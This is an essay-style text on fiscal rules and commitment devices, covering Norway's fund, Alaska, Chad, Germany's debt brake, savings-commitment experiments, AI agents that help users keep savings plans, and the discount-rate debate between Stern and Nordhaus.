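In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador and colleagues found that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving, in effect a cap on spending. This minimum is enough on its own if the distribution of possible needs meets a certain condition. Many common distributions meet it, and nearly all do when the bias is slight. Ambrus and Egorov corrected two of the paper's results in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*. They showed that the best arrangement may also destroy some resources when the need is greatest, which Amador and colleagues had ruled out in those cases. In practice, this might be a fine that benefits nobody.

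In practice, a government with high needs this year will probably have high needs next year too. Halac and Yared found that the best rule then lets a government spend heavily today, followed by an excessively loose limit tomorrow. A government whose needs are really low expects them to stay low and knows that it would waste money under a loose limit, so it has less reason to exaggerate its needs today. But when tomorrow comes, the government would rather have a sensible limit, so the best rule is time-inconsistent too. Without a way to commit to it, a government is left with a simpler debt limit that it resets each year. Even with commitment, a long run of high needs under the best rule may push the government to the most debt it can carry.

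All this assumes that a government obeys its rule. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2019) studies a government that can break its rule and take a limited penalty. If the distribution of spending needs meets a certain condition, the best rule is a deficit limit that triggers the largest available penalty whenever the government exceeds it. Letting the government exceed the limit in the worst years makes sense only if penalties are weak and such years are rare.

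### Norway's fund

The Norwegian state owns the Government Pension Fund Global, the largest sovereign wealth fund in the world. Parliament has made the finance ministry responsible for the fund, and the central bank invests the money under a mandate from the ministry. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Governance model* (2025), decisions that materially change the fund's risk go to parliament before they take effect.

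Norwegian law requires all the state's net cash flow from petroleum to go into the fund, and only parliament can authorise withdrawals. The fiscal rule of 2001, a separate guideline, ties withdrawals over time to the fund's expected return after inflation. The government estimated that return at 4 per cent in 2001 and lowered the estimate to 3 per cent in 2017. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework* (2022) adds that the government should use withdrawals to steady the economy and spread the effect of large changes in the fund's value over several years. The rule therefore limits average withdrawals. They rose above 3 per cent in the pandemic year of 2020 and have to stay below it in ordinary years to compensate.

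In October 2026 the government proposed to withdraw 608.4 billion kroner for the 2027 budget, up from 583.4 billion in 2026. Solsvik and Wagner (2026), in *Norwegische Regierung will mehr Geld aus Staatsfonds entnehmen*, put this at 2.7 per cent of the fund, which implies a fund of about 22.5 trillion kroner, or €2.1 trillion. At 3 per cent the government could take about 676 billion, and at the old rate of 4 per cent about 900 billion. If it took 4 per cent while the investments earned only 3, the fund would shrink by about 1 per cent a year in real terms and halve in about 70 years, not counting new oil money. At 3 per cent, it would keep its real value indefinitely. (Whether later generations, who may well be richer, should get as much as this one depends on the discount rate.)

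Norway delegates the investing to its central bank, which has no say in how much the government withdraws from the fund. Parliament keeps the decision to be patient and renews it in every budget. The fiscal rule is not a law, so an ordinary majority could withdraw 5 per cent of the fund next year. The current minority government has to negotiate with four other parties to pass its budget, and any of them could ask for more spending.

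The government could also change the estimate of the return and leave the rule alone. It did this in 2017, when it tightened the limit on spending by cutting the estimate to 3 per cent. NewsinEnglish.no reported the cut as a way of following actual returns rather than a change to the rule. The government could just as easily present an increase as a technical matter. An increase of half a percentage point would now allow about 113 billion kroner more spending a year.

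The rule has survived partly because the fund has grown so fast that governments have been able to spend more and more without breaking it. The IMF reports that the fund rose from about 400 per cent of mainland GDP (which leaves out oil and gas) in 2023 to about 490 per cent in 2024. Three per cent of the fund rose from 12 to nearly 15 per cent of mainland GDP in that one year.

A long fall in the markets would be a harder test. If the fund lost a third of its value, 3 per cent of what remained would be about 450 billion kroner, some 158 billion less than the government wants to spend from the fund in 2027. Fund money covers over a quarter of budget spending, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026*. Smoothing the cuts would soften them but keep withdrawals high while the fund was small. In a discussion note reported by the trade publication IPE, the fund's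 managers warned that spending more in downturns raises the risk of running the fund down, and that cutting deficits gradually afterwards can offset this.

Parliament can change the manager's instructions quickly. In 2025 it suspended the fund's ethics-based share sales, a few weeks after the Trump administration had criticised the fund for selling its stake in Caterpillar. In October 2026 a government commission recommended looser ethical rules that would let the fund buy shares in large Western defence companies, according to HotNews.ro's *Norvegia pregătește schimbări majore pentru fondul său suveran*. The finance ministry plans to present its own proposals in spring 2027.

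### Alaska and Chad

Alaska gave its oil fund stronger legal protection. A 1976 constitutional amendment sends at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties to the Permanent Fund, and the legislature cannot spend the principal unless voters amend the constitution again. It can spend the investment earnings by a simple majority vote.

Since 1982 Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from the earnings of its Permanent Fund. Jay Hammond, the governor who championed the dividend, wanted Alaskans to have a personal reason to defend the fund. They did so in a 1999 advisory vote, when 83 per cent of voters opposed using some of the earnings to balance the state budget.

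After oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend. Alaska's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017, so the legislature and governor now set the dividend each year and need not follow the statutory formula. A 2018 law capped total yearly draws at 5.25 per cent of the fund's average value over several years, and the cap later fell to 5 per cent. The fund can sustain this only if its investments earn about 5 per cent above inflation. In 2025 the dividend was $1,000, the same nominal amount as the first one in 1982.

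Alaska's dividend gives voters a reason to protect the fund's capital, but it is also money spent in the present. Recipients have no obvious reason to want a smaller draw from the fund, and much of Alaskan politics since 2016 has been a fight over how to split the draw between dividends and public services.

The World Bank acted as an outside enforcer for Chad's oil fund. In return for the Bank's support for an oil pipeline, Chad passed a law in 1999 that set aside 10 per cent of its direct oil revenue for future generations. In December 2005, with rebels attacking in the east, parliament abolished the fund and freed the money for other uses. The World Bank suspended its loans to Chad, with about $124 million still undisbursed, and had the country's oil revenue account frozen. Chad's president threatened to halt oil production, and the two sides reached a settlement in 2006 that did not restore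 the fund. In 2008 Chad repaid the pipeline loans early and the World Bank withdrew.

Chad's case fits Halac and Yared's account of limited enforcement. The government had, or at least claimed to have, a large need to spend, and oil soon brought in far more each year than the World Bank could withhold. Unlike Alaska's fund, Chad's also had no domestic group with a reason to defend it.

### Germany's debt brake

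Countries without oil money to save can still limit their borrowing. Germany wrote such a limit, the debt brake, into its constitution in 2009. It held the federal government's structural deficit, which is adjusted for the business cycle, to 0.35 per cent of GDP, and required the states to balance their budgets from 2020. Parliament could suspend it in a natural disaster or an emergency beyond the government's control, but had to adopt a repayment plan.

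Germany's debt brake seemed to work well for most of the 2010s. Public debt fell from about 80 per cent of GDP in 2010 to about 60 per cent in 2019, although growth and low interest rates contributed. Parliament then suspended the limit from 2020 to 2022. The government tried to keep €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing for climate projects, but the Constitutional Court struck this down in November 2023, and parliament had to declare an emergency for 2023 retroactively. McCallum asked who would enforce central bankers' contracts. The debt brake was enforced by a court whose judges had no budget of their own to protect.

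The court can enforce the constitution, but it can't stop parliament from amending it. Friedrich Merz's Christian Democrats campaigned in the February 2025 election on keeping the debt brake. Less than a month after winning, they voted with the Social Democrats and Greens to loosen it. Defence spending above 1 per cent of GDP no longer counts towards the limit, the states may together run a deficit of up to 0.35 per cent of GDP, and a separate €500 billion fund pays for infrastructure and climate projects. The change needed a two-thirds majority in both chambers. The parties passed it in the outgoing Bundestag because opponents would have had enough seats to block it in the new one.

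The main parties had serious reasons for the change, since Russia was at war in Ukraine and American protection looked less certain. But the episode shows that even a rule that needs a two-thirds majority to change can be changed quickly when those parties agree, and that they can choose which parliament votes on it.

The government then appointed 15 experts to design a lasting reform. In July 2026 they failed to agree and were preparing three rival proposals, according to the Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Reform der Schuldenbremse*. Most of them thought that a limit on the structural deficit was a good tool and that defence should eventually come back under it. Members close to the Christian Democrats wanted this to happen between 2029 and 2035, which would cut federal borrowing by over €100 billion a year, compared with tax revenue of a little over €400 billion. Members close to the Social Democrats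 wanted to take until 2040, and wanted an extra 0.8 per cent of GDP a year for investment. *Expertenkommission erwägt atmende Schuldenbremse* (dts Nachrichtenagentur, 2026) reported that the experts did agree that the present brake does not keep public finances stable.

A government can meet a borrowing limit by neglecting its bridges and railways, which leaves later taxpayers with a repair bill instead of debt. The limit makes the government more patient only if it responds by cutting spending that benefits people today.

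### How often governments keep to their rules

Halac and Yared count 80 countries with budget rules in 2009, up from 7 in 1990, and the IMF counted about 105 at the end of 2021. But EU countries have met the EU's numerical rules in only a little over half of all cases since 1998, according to a database kept by the secretariat of the European Fiscal Board, which advises the European Commission. France and Germany both exceeded the deficit limit in 2003 and escaped punishment.

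The IMF estimates that about nine in ten countries with deficit limits exceeded them in 2020. Many used formal escape clauses, which had been rare in earlier crises. The EU suspended its limits from 2020 to 2023, and in July 2025 it let 15 members exceed them again to spend more on defence.

A government can break a limit and still borrow less than it would have without one. Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender of the IMF compared actual European deficits with an estimate of what they would have been without the EU's ceiling of 3 per cent of GDP. They found fewer very large deficits, but also fewer surpluses, with more countries close to 3 per cent. Amador and colleagues' model predicts bunching at the ceiling but not fewer surpluses. Some governments may have treated the ceiling as a target.

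Breaking a budget rule in a pandemic is also consistent with Halac and Yared's theory, in which exceeding a limit can be right in rare, extreme years. The theory does not easily justify breaking the rule nearly half the time. The penalties are probably too weak, or the limits too tight for governments to take seriously.

### A rule, a manager or a delegate with judgement

A numerical rule is easy to check, so voters can notice a breach without knowing much about public finance. But the same limit applies in a real emergency as when a government simply wants to spend more. Governments usually get around such a rule rather than repeal it, by exempting a category of spending, moving it to a special fund or adjusting an estimate on which the limit depends.

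A manager bound by a mandate solves only part of the problem. Norway's central bank can hold shares through a crash and keep politicians from steering the money to favoured firms at home. But it cannot stop withdrawals, so a legislature that wants the money can take it without dismissing the bank or even criticising its work.

A delegate with judgement could in principle do better than a fund or a budget rule. Amador and colleagues point out that if an outsider could verify the government's needs, a contract based on them would achieve the original plan in full, with no trade-off between commitment and flexibility. An expert body with access to the government's books might come close to this. But budgets determine who pays and who benefits, and governments rarely delegate that choice. Most independent fiscal councils can only forecast, assess and advise.

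Puerto Rico is an exception. In 2016, when the island's elected government was close to default, the US Congress set up a board that can impose a budget on it. The people bound by the board did not choose it. Its members also risked dismissal, as Lisa Cook did as a Federal Reserve governor, and in 2025 President Trump moved to dismiss most of them.

Since 2001, Chile has set government spending by a rule that relies on expert judgement. Spending is based on the revenue the government would expect if the economy and the copper price were at their long-run levels, and independent panels supply the estimates behind those levels. A finance minister therefore can't raise spending by predicting a copper boom. However, the government still chooses the target for the budget balance and has loosened it several times.

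## Do people want to be bound, and would they let an agent bind them?

Researchers can test whether people want to be bound by offering them a way to restrict their own future choices, such as a locked savings account, and seeing who accepts. This works because the choice binds only the person who makes it, whereas a parliament that adopts a budget rule also binds its successors, who may not want it. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) counted 33 studies that made such offers, all but two of them from the previous ten years.

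### Why anyone would pay to lose options

In 1981 Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin described a person as a small organisation, with a planner who cares about the person's whole life and a series of doers who each care only about their own moment. The planner can change the doers' incentives or take options away from them. David Laibson's 1997 paper used the present-bias model instead, and showed why someone who knows that her $\beta$ is below 1 may want assets that are hard to sell, such as a house or a pension, because next year's self cannot easily spend them.

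Suppose a woman can spend 100 next month, or save it and later enjoy something worth 150. Her $\beta$ is one half and she has no other discounting. Today both dates are in the future, so saving is worth 75 to her and spending 50. Next month spending will be worth 100 and saving still only 75, so she will spend. A lock that stops her is worth 25 to her now. A fine for spending would also stop her if it exceeded 25 and she paid it on the spot, or exceeded 50 and she paid it later, because she halves later losses too.

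The lock becomes less attractive if her needs are uncertain. Suppose she might need the money badly next month, in which case spending it would be worth 250. Judged by her own plan, the lock leaves her 50 better off in an ordinary month and 100 worse off in an emergency. If the chance of an emergency is above one in three, she should refuse the lock even if it is free. Laibson (2015) used similar reasoning to argue that few present-biased people should want to commit themselves. Ericson (2018), in a review written with Laibson, likewise noted that people who put a high weight on the present do not necessarily want commitment.

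She may also misjudge her own bias. The table shows what happens in the example if she chooses a fine in advance, payable on the spot, that she thinks is just large enough.

| The $\beta$ she expects to have | What she signs | What she does next month (true $\beta$ of 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Nothing, because she expects to save anyway | Spends |
| 0.6 | A fine of 12 | Spends and pays the 12 |
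| 0.5 | A fine of 26 | Saves and pays nothing |

The woman who half understands herself does worst. She knows enough to sign a contract but not enough to sign one that works.

### What people chose when researchers asked

The best-known experiment took place at a small rural bank in the Philippines. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and offered 710 of them an account that blocked withdrawals until a date or savings target they chose. It paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary account and differed only in this restriction, but 202 people (28.4 per cent) opened one. After a year, average savings among everyone assigned to the offer, including those who turned it down, had risen by about 411 pesos ($8) more than in the control group, a difference equal to 81 per cent of the assigned group's initial savings.

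The survey had also asked people to choose between 200 pesos now and 300 in a month, and then between 200 in six months and 300 in seven. About 27 per cent were impatient in the first choice and patient in the second. Women who switched were more likely to open the account, which suggests that some of the demand came from present bias. The link was weaker for men and not statistically significant.

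The average does not show how many clients failed. John (2016), in *When Commitment Fails*, points out that half the clients made no deposit after the first, and that only six of the 62 who set a target amount reached it within a year.

Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tried a harsher contract with about 2,000 Filipino smokers. Smokers who signed paid money into an account for six months, then took a urine test for nicotine and lost the money to charity if they failed. Only 11 per cent of those offered the contract signed. The offer raised the share of people who passed by 3 percentage points, and a difference remained in surprise tests at twelve months. But by John's account, 66 per cent of those who signed failed, and they forfeited 277 pesos on average.

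Frank Schilbach's experiment in Chennai used rewards instead of penalties. For three weeks, 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers visited his office daily and took a breath test. About half preferred payments that depended on being sober to unconditional payments at least as large. The sobriety payments raised savings by about half and reduced daytime drinking. A driver who turned up sober was paid the same day, and present-biased people respond more to a reward today than to a penalty months away.

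John's own experiment, with 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines, closely resembles the middle row of the table. Half of them were offered an account that required regular deposits and charged a penalty, which they set themselves, if they stopped. About 27 per cent of those offered it accepted. By the date each person had set as a goal, the offer had raised savings by 429 pesos on average, nearly three times the effect of an account that only restricted withdrawals. This fits Amador and colleagues' result that the best arrangement sets a minimum level of saving. But 55 per cent of those who accepted defaulted and lost 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage.

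Most clients either stopped right after the opening deposit or completed the whole plan. Random misfortunes would have spread the defaults out, so bad luck does not explain them well. Four in five had picked the smallest penalty the bank allowed. People who understood their own bias better were less likely to sign, and less likely to default if they did.

Carrera and colleagues raise the possibility that some people who sign commitment contracts do not want commitment. They offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between an unconditional $80 and $80 only if they made a minimum number of visits in four weeks. Nobody could earn more by taking the conditional offer, yet 64 per cent took it when the minimum was 8 visits, 49 per cent when it was 12 and 32 per cent when it was 16. The researchers then offered $80 for going *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27 and 34 per cent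 took that too. About half of the people who signed up to go more also signed up to go less.

It's hard to think of a self-control problem that would lead someone to want both a contract to go to the gym more and a contract to go less. More likely, people find such offers hard to evaluate and sometimes choose wrongly. When researchers told members how often people at their gym overestimate their own attendance, demand fell for the contracts to go more.

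The 12-visit contract added about 3.5 gym visits over the four weeks, but Carrera and colleagues estimate that the average person who took a contract ended up worse off, by $7.91 for 8 visits, $18.69 for 12 and $10.51 for 16. Many missed the threshold and lost the $80, and others put off going and then crammed their visits into the last days. The average $\beta$ was 0.55, while people thought theirs was 0.84, so they recognised only about a third of their bias. A plain subsidy for each visit, with no threshold, would have done more good. The estimates depend on a model of why people go to the gym, and Carrera and colleagues say that contracts may do better in other areas.

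### Savings plans that people can leave

The largest experiments in helping people save do not bind anyone. Under automatic enrolment, an employer puts new staff into the pension plan unless they opt out. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found in 2001 that this raised participation at one American company from 49 to 86 per cent. Automatic enrolment relies on procrastination, since leaving the plan takes effort and people put it off.

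Save More Tomorrow, designed by Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi, asks employees to agree now to put part of each future pay rise into their pension. When they agree, both the sacrifice and the reward are in the future, so present bias does not deter them. Their take-home pay never falls, and they may leave the plan at any time. At the first company to try it, savings among those who joined rose from 3.5 to 13.6 per cent of income in 40 months.

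That figure covers people who chose to join and stayed with the company. A 2024 study by James Choi, Laibson and three co-authors followed nine American pension plans for longer and found that many employees cashed out their pensions when they changed jobs, some before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions. Many also opted out when the first automatic increase came due. In the long run, automatic enrolment raised saving by about 0.6 per cent of income, and automatic increases by another 0.3 per cent. A policy that relies on people not getting round to leaving stops working when something, such as a new job, makes them deal with their pension.

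*Set it and Forget it* (Gargano and Rossi, 2025) studies an Italian app that invests small sums in mutual funds. Users can write rules, such as a fixed deposit each month, and 41 per cent do. Late in 2024 a random group of new users received messages recommending the rules, which roughly doubled adoption from about 15 per cent. Because the group was random, the study could separate the effect of the rules from differences between the people who use them and those who don't, and it found that the rules raised saving. The rules also stopped users from buying more after prices had risen, a habit that cost those who deposited by hand about 1.5 per cent a year compared with the returns of the funds they bought. Users who automated everything earned as much as the funds did.

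But users tended to switch on rules after good returns and suspend them in downturns, so some of their bad timing shifted from when they deposited to when they used the rules. They mostly said they used rules because of procrastination and the effort of deciding. Non-users mentioned flexibility, confidence in their own discipline and unsteady incomes.

### An agent that can judge exceptions

People reasonably want flexibility, and a locked account cannot provide much of it. The Philippine bank let clients withdraw early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, if they brought a hospital bill, a death certificate or an official's letter. Ashraf and colleagues report that nobody used these exceptions in the first six months. A list like this also leaves out many other reasons to withdraw, such as repairing a broken boiler or buying stock for a shop at a low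 price.

An AI agent with access to someone's bank account, bills and messages could consider cases that nobody listed in advance. In the earlier example, with a one-in-three chance of an emergency, the lock is worth nothing on average. An agent that recognised every emergency would be worth 33, because it would gain her 50 in two months out of three and cost her nothing in the third. An agent that judged correctly only 70 per cent of the time in either kind of month would still be worth about 13, so even one with mediocre judgement may be better than a lock.

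*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) tested whether language models could decide on a user's behalf which permissions to grant to phone apps. Personalised decisions matched the user's own about 70 per cent of the time. The success rate was between 79 and 99 per cent once users' comments on the disagreements were taken into account. The paper recommends handing uncertain cases back to the user. That is sensible for app permissions, but when the user is tempted, it returns the decision to the person the agent is meant to restrain.

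An agent that accepts explanations also gives the user a reason to invent them, whereas a bank clerk who asks for a hospital bill is hard to fool. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (2025) describes an assistant that avoids part of this problem by comparing the activity on a user's screen with what she said she was going to do. It doesn't have to take her word for what she is doing, and unlike an ordinary blocker it can tell work from distraction on the same website, but she has to let it watch her screen.

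### Would people choose a more patient agent?

Some evidence suggests that handing over a choice works as a commitment. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which a group has to reach a shared target or risk losing its money. Groups reached the target significantly more often when members picked a ready-made software agent, or programmed one, to play for them. An agent kept contributing where a person might have reacted angrily to others who gave little. Even players who could revise their agent's programme between games stayed committed to the target. Afterwards, though, most participants said they would rather play themselves, perhaps because the gains had been very unequal. The agents in these experiments restrained emotion and distrust of others, which leaves open whether they would also restrain impatience.

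In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked 300 Americans how many tokens in 60 days would be as good as 150 tokens in 30 days. The average answer was 300. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, gave 175 when choosing for a human user, so it was far more patient. On average, they predicted it would give 282, close to their own answer, and those who had used such systems more did not predict any better.

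The stakes were tiny, since 150 tokens were worth 15 cents, and newer models may choose differently. The choice had no immediate option, so we cannot tell from it whether the model lacks present bias. But it suggests that someone could hand her savings to an agent without realizing it is more patient than she is. She might by luck get restraint she wanted, but if she had a good reason to want the money early, she would lose out and might not notice.

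People may be more willing to trust an agent with a clear aim than one that imitates them. In experiments on risky choices summarised in TWI's *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, most participants were happy to delegate to an algorithm that maximised their expected winnings, but clearly fewer delegated to one that tried to match their past choices. If the same holds for patience, people might more easily accept an agent that simply aims to put no extra weight on today than one that copies them, including their present bias.

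People who accept a patient agent won't necessarily accept one they can't overrule. An agent they can overrule at any time can remind and persuade them but can't bind them. The Italian savers who turned down automatic rules because they wanted flexibility might well accept an agent that only reminds them and refuse one that holds them to a plan.

### When today's request contradicts yesterday's

Suppose a user tells her agent on Monday to put €200 a month into savings and not to let her stop, and on Friday she tells it to stop. An agent that always follows the latest message cannot bind her, but one that always follows the earlier message would keep her locked in even in an emergency. AI developers' guidance about users' long-term interests does not by itself settle which message the agent should follow.

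The gym experiment is a good reason not to treat Monday's user as the real one, because a person who signs up both to go more and to go less has not revealed a deep preference in either contract. Friday's user may also have learned something since Monday. The agent needs a way to tell a changed mind from a passing temptation, and the most useful clue is whether the user still makes the request after a delay.

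A cooling-off period can help distinguish temptation from a real change in circumstances. In the earlier example, the woman prefers spending 100 today to saving for 150. If a request to release the money takes effect only after a month, she compares spending worth 50 with saving worth 75 and leaves the money alone. Someone whose circumstances have really changed will still want the money after the wait. British gambling rules use a similar delay. An online betting firm must lower a customer's deposit limit as soon as she asks, but must wait at least 24 hours before raising it.

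The right length of the delay is harder to set, since the model does not define how long "now" lasts. It may be ten minutes for a cigarette and several weeks for a holiday. A delay also does the most harm in a true emergency, so an agent's judgement is useful there. The agent could release money for a hospital bill at once and make everything else wait.

People often weaken a commitment a little at a time rather than cancel it. *Not Now, Ask Later*, a 2021 paper by Geza Kovacs and colleagues, found that users of a tool for cutting time online chose weaker settings as time went on, though they expected to return to stronger ones very soon. If a user asks for an easier setting "just for this week", an agent could grant it and restore the old one on Monday without asking again.

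A second confirmation on the same screen does less, because the same tempted person answers twice. When it works, it works by being a nuisance. *A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use* (2025) lists tools that make people type a long number before opening an app, or state a reason before the phone unlocks. Present bias makes such small obstacles surprisingly effective, since the effort comes now and counts in full. In the example, an immediate nuisance worth just over 25 deters the user as much as a later fine of more than 50. Stronger obstacles generally reduce screen time more, according to *SwitchTube* (2026), but they may also make people rebel against the tool, and a user who deletes the agent has overridden it permanently.

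The last option is to let someone else decide. The website stickK lets people stake money on their own goals and name a referee to report whether they succeed. Under Dutch law, a psychiatric patient can state while well that doctors should treat him in a later crisis even if he then refuses, but compulsory treatment still needs a judge's approval. For a savings agent, a friend or relative could have the power to approve an early withdrawal.

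However, an appointed person is not necessarily more patient than the user. In *I Choose For You* (2026), an experiment on choices made for others, the most common pattern was that people were more impatient about someone else's consumption than about their own. A friend who hears a plausible story on a Friday night may well say yes, and saying no is hard for the friend too. The user would do better to name someone only to check a fact, such as whether the boiler is broken, and let the instruction she gave on Monday determine how patient to be.

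Perhaps she should also have to give that instruction twice. A day's wait before a commitment starts would do little harm, and it would stop some people from committing to contracts they don't understand. It wouldn't help those who misjudge their own bias, since they would probably make the same mistake the next day. For them the agent could begin with a small fine or a short lock, and suggest a stronger one only if the first didn't work.

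## Which discount rate a patient delegate should use

The savings agent in the previous section could be as patient as the plan its user made before she was tempted. That doesn't work for a sea wall or a power station, which mostly benefits people not yet born. A principal who wants a patient delegate for such decisions has to specify how patient it should be. Economists disagree widely about this, most openly over climate change.

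### Ramsey's rule

The standard formula for a discount rate goes back to a 1928 paper by the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

$$r = d + ng$$

Here $d$ is pure time preference, the yearly rate at which people's wellbeing loses weight merely because it comes later. Only $d$ measures patience in the strict sense, while $g$ is the growth rate of consumption per person. The value of $n$ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, and therefore how much society dislikes inequality. An extra pound does half as much good for someone twice as rich if $n$ is 1, and a quarter as much if $n$ is 2.

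If people get richer by $g$ per cent a year, an extra pound does them about $n$ times $g$ per cent less good each year. That good also counts for $d$ per cent less with each year it is delayed. An investment is worth making only if its annual return is at least the sum of these two rates.

In 2006 Nicholas Stern, then head of the British government's economic service, published a review that called for deep and immediate cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. The Yale economist William Nordhaus, who had built one of the first models of the economics of climate change, thought Stern's discount rate was far too low. The table uses the inputs from a 2008 version of Nordhaus's model.

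| | $d$ (%) | $n$ | $g$ (%) | Discount rate (%) | Value today of losing 1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 249,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 5.5 | 4,700 |
| Stern's $d$, Nordhaus's $n$ and $g$ | 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 4.1 | 18,000 |

Someone who uses Stern's rate would pay over 50 times as much to prevent the same loss. (Nordhaus's rate falls as growth slows. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, put his long-term rate at 4.5 per cent, which makes the loss worth about 12,000.)

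Only about a third of the gap between 1.4 and 5.5 per cent comes from patience. The rest comes from $n$ and $g$, so the third row is much closer to Nordhaus's figure than to Stern's.

Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, found the same thing when he ran his model three times. With his own inputs at the time, a $d$ that started at 3 per cent and an $n$ of 1, the best carbon price for 2005 was about $17 per ton of carbon. With $d$ at 0.1 per cent, it rose to $159. When he kept $d$ at 0.1 per cent but raised $n$ to 2.25, so that the model again matched actual interest rates and saving, the price fell to about $20. A delegate can therefore be almost perfectly patient and still want only modest climate action now, if it strongly dislikes taking money from today's people to benefit richer people later.

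### Reading the rate off markets

Nordhaus chose his inputs so that the formula would match the actual return on investments, which he took to be roughly 5 per cent a year. The best argument for this is that money spent on cutting emissions could earn more elsewhere. If spending 100 on cutting emissions brings benefits worth 724 in a century, the return is 2 per cent a year. The same 100 invested at 5 per cent would grow to about 13,150. People living then would be far better off with the investment, and could use some of it to cope with a warmer climate. Nordhaus therefore wanted countries to invest first in machines, education and research, and to cut emissions more steeply as they grew richer.

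The argument assumes that someone actually invests the 100 and that every government for a century leaves it alone. Chad abolished its oil fund for future generations within seven years. If the real alternative to a sea wall is a tax cut that people spend at once, later generations get neither the wall nor the 13,150. A principal who could protect an investment for that long would have less need for a patient delegate.

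It is also unclear which market the delegate should take the rate from. Drupp and colleagues cite figures showing that government bonds around the world earned about 1.8 per cent a year after inflation between 1900 and 2016, and short-term government bills only 0.8. Shares and business investment earn more, partly because they are risky. A sea wall might deserve a lower rate than a factory, since it pays off most if the future goes badly. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was sceptical of Stern's formal analysis but also thought economists were much less sure than they seemed about which interest rate to use for climate change.

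*Discounting Nordhaus* raises a different objection, that a planner who copies the market return on capital in effect adopts the preferences of the people who own the capital. The people who will live with the damage in 2150 don't trade in today's markets.

Still, market rates have the advantage of reflecting choices that people make with their own money. Nordhaus calculated that applying Stern's inputs to the whole economy would nearly double the world's net saving rate and cut consumption by about 14 per cent, or $6 trillion a year, a change nobody had voted for. A delegate with a higher discount factor than its principal could cause the same kind of oversaving.

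### Deriving the rate from ethics

Stern, like Ramsey, held that a person's date of birth is no reason to count her wellbeing for less. He discounted future wellbeing only because there may be nobody left to benefit. His $d$ of 0.1 per cent represents the yearly chance of extinction, which adds up to nearly one in ten over a century.

The case for this view is clearest with lives instead of money. At a $d$ of 1.5 per cent, a death in 100 years counts for less than a quarter of a death today. This discount applies even if future people are no richer, and it is hard to see how one could justify it to the person who dies.

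Nordhaus replied by working out what a near-zero $d$ implies. Suppose scientists discover a quirk in the climate that will cost 0.01 per cent of output every year from 2200 onwards. By his calculation, Stern's approach would justify paying about $7 trillion today, or 15 per cent of a year's world consumption, to prevent it. If there were only a one in ten chance that the quirk existed, removing it would still be worth about $1 trillion, and almost as much if the losses started in 2400. He also worried that a government that hardly discounts the future might start a war now because of a weapon that another country could build in a century.

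That is a serious warning about patient delegates with a lot of power, but a higher $d$ seems a poor remedy for the danger. Starting a war over the year 2126 is unwise because nobody knows what will happen then. A delegate that accounted for this uncertainty would usually wait for better information, however much it cared about the people alive in 2126.

Others in the dispute accept that ethics should set the rate but deny that it requires a $d$ near zero. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, objected that Stern had ignored a tradition, going back to David Hume, that allows people to care more about those close to them. On that view a parent may put her children before strangers, and perhaps this generation may put its grandchildren before people in 2300. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, points out that this argument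 is limited, because family ties link us to only some of the people in any century, and a stranger in 2300 is no more of a stranger than one in 2100. But he suggests that the limit may disappear if humanity as a whole can be partial to itself, as it might be when it decides about the climate.

Equal treatment of generations can also conflict with equal treatment of people alive at the same time. Most people give their own old age less weight than their youth. In an example from Eden (2023), a planner who respects that preference and weighs all generations equally lets 80-year-olds consume only a tenth of what 20-year-olds do. To give both age groups the same consumption, the planner has to discount later generations at the same rate as individuals discount their own later years. Someone who wants equality among people alive at the same time may therefore have to accept a $d$ well above zero.

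Nordhaus thought it would be simpler and more honest for a government to set a limit on warming directly than to use the low rate for the climate and the market rate for everything else. Similarly, a principal who knows which long-term outcome it wants can write that outcome into the mandate instead of looking for a delegate whose patience would produce it.

### What the experts recommend

The dispute looks easier to resolve in surveys. In 2014 Drupp and colleagues wrote to 627 economists who had published on discounting, and 185 gave figures. The median recommended rate for projects lasting over a century was 2 per cent, and answers ranged from 0 to 10 per cent. About 92 per cent could accept a rate between 1 and 3 per cent, and more than three quarters could accept 2 per cent.

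They agreed less about the reasons. The most common answer for $d$ was zero, but the median was 0.5 per cent and the highest was 8 per cent. Four in five thought both ethics and market returns should count. Those who relied only on market returns tended to recommend a rate about 2 percentage points higher than those who relied only on ethics.

When Drupp and colleagues put each expert's own inputs into Ramsey's rule, the median result was 3 per cent, a percentage point above what the experts recommended. Many thought the simple rule left too much out. One omission is uncertainty about growth. A careful planner saves extra in case the future turns out poor, which lowers the rate. Drupp and colleagues cite an estimate that this effect averages about 1 percentage point worldwide.

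Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put the same questions to 46 philosophers who had written about discounting. Of the 29 who replied, only 11 named a rate. Their mean was 2.27 per cent, identical to the economists', and all but one of them could accept 2 per cent. The philosophers were more patient than the economists (a median $d$ of 0.075 per cent against 0.5 per cent) but also more averse to inequality (a median $n$ of 1.25 against 1), and the two differences cancelled out.

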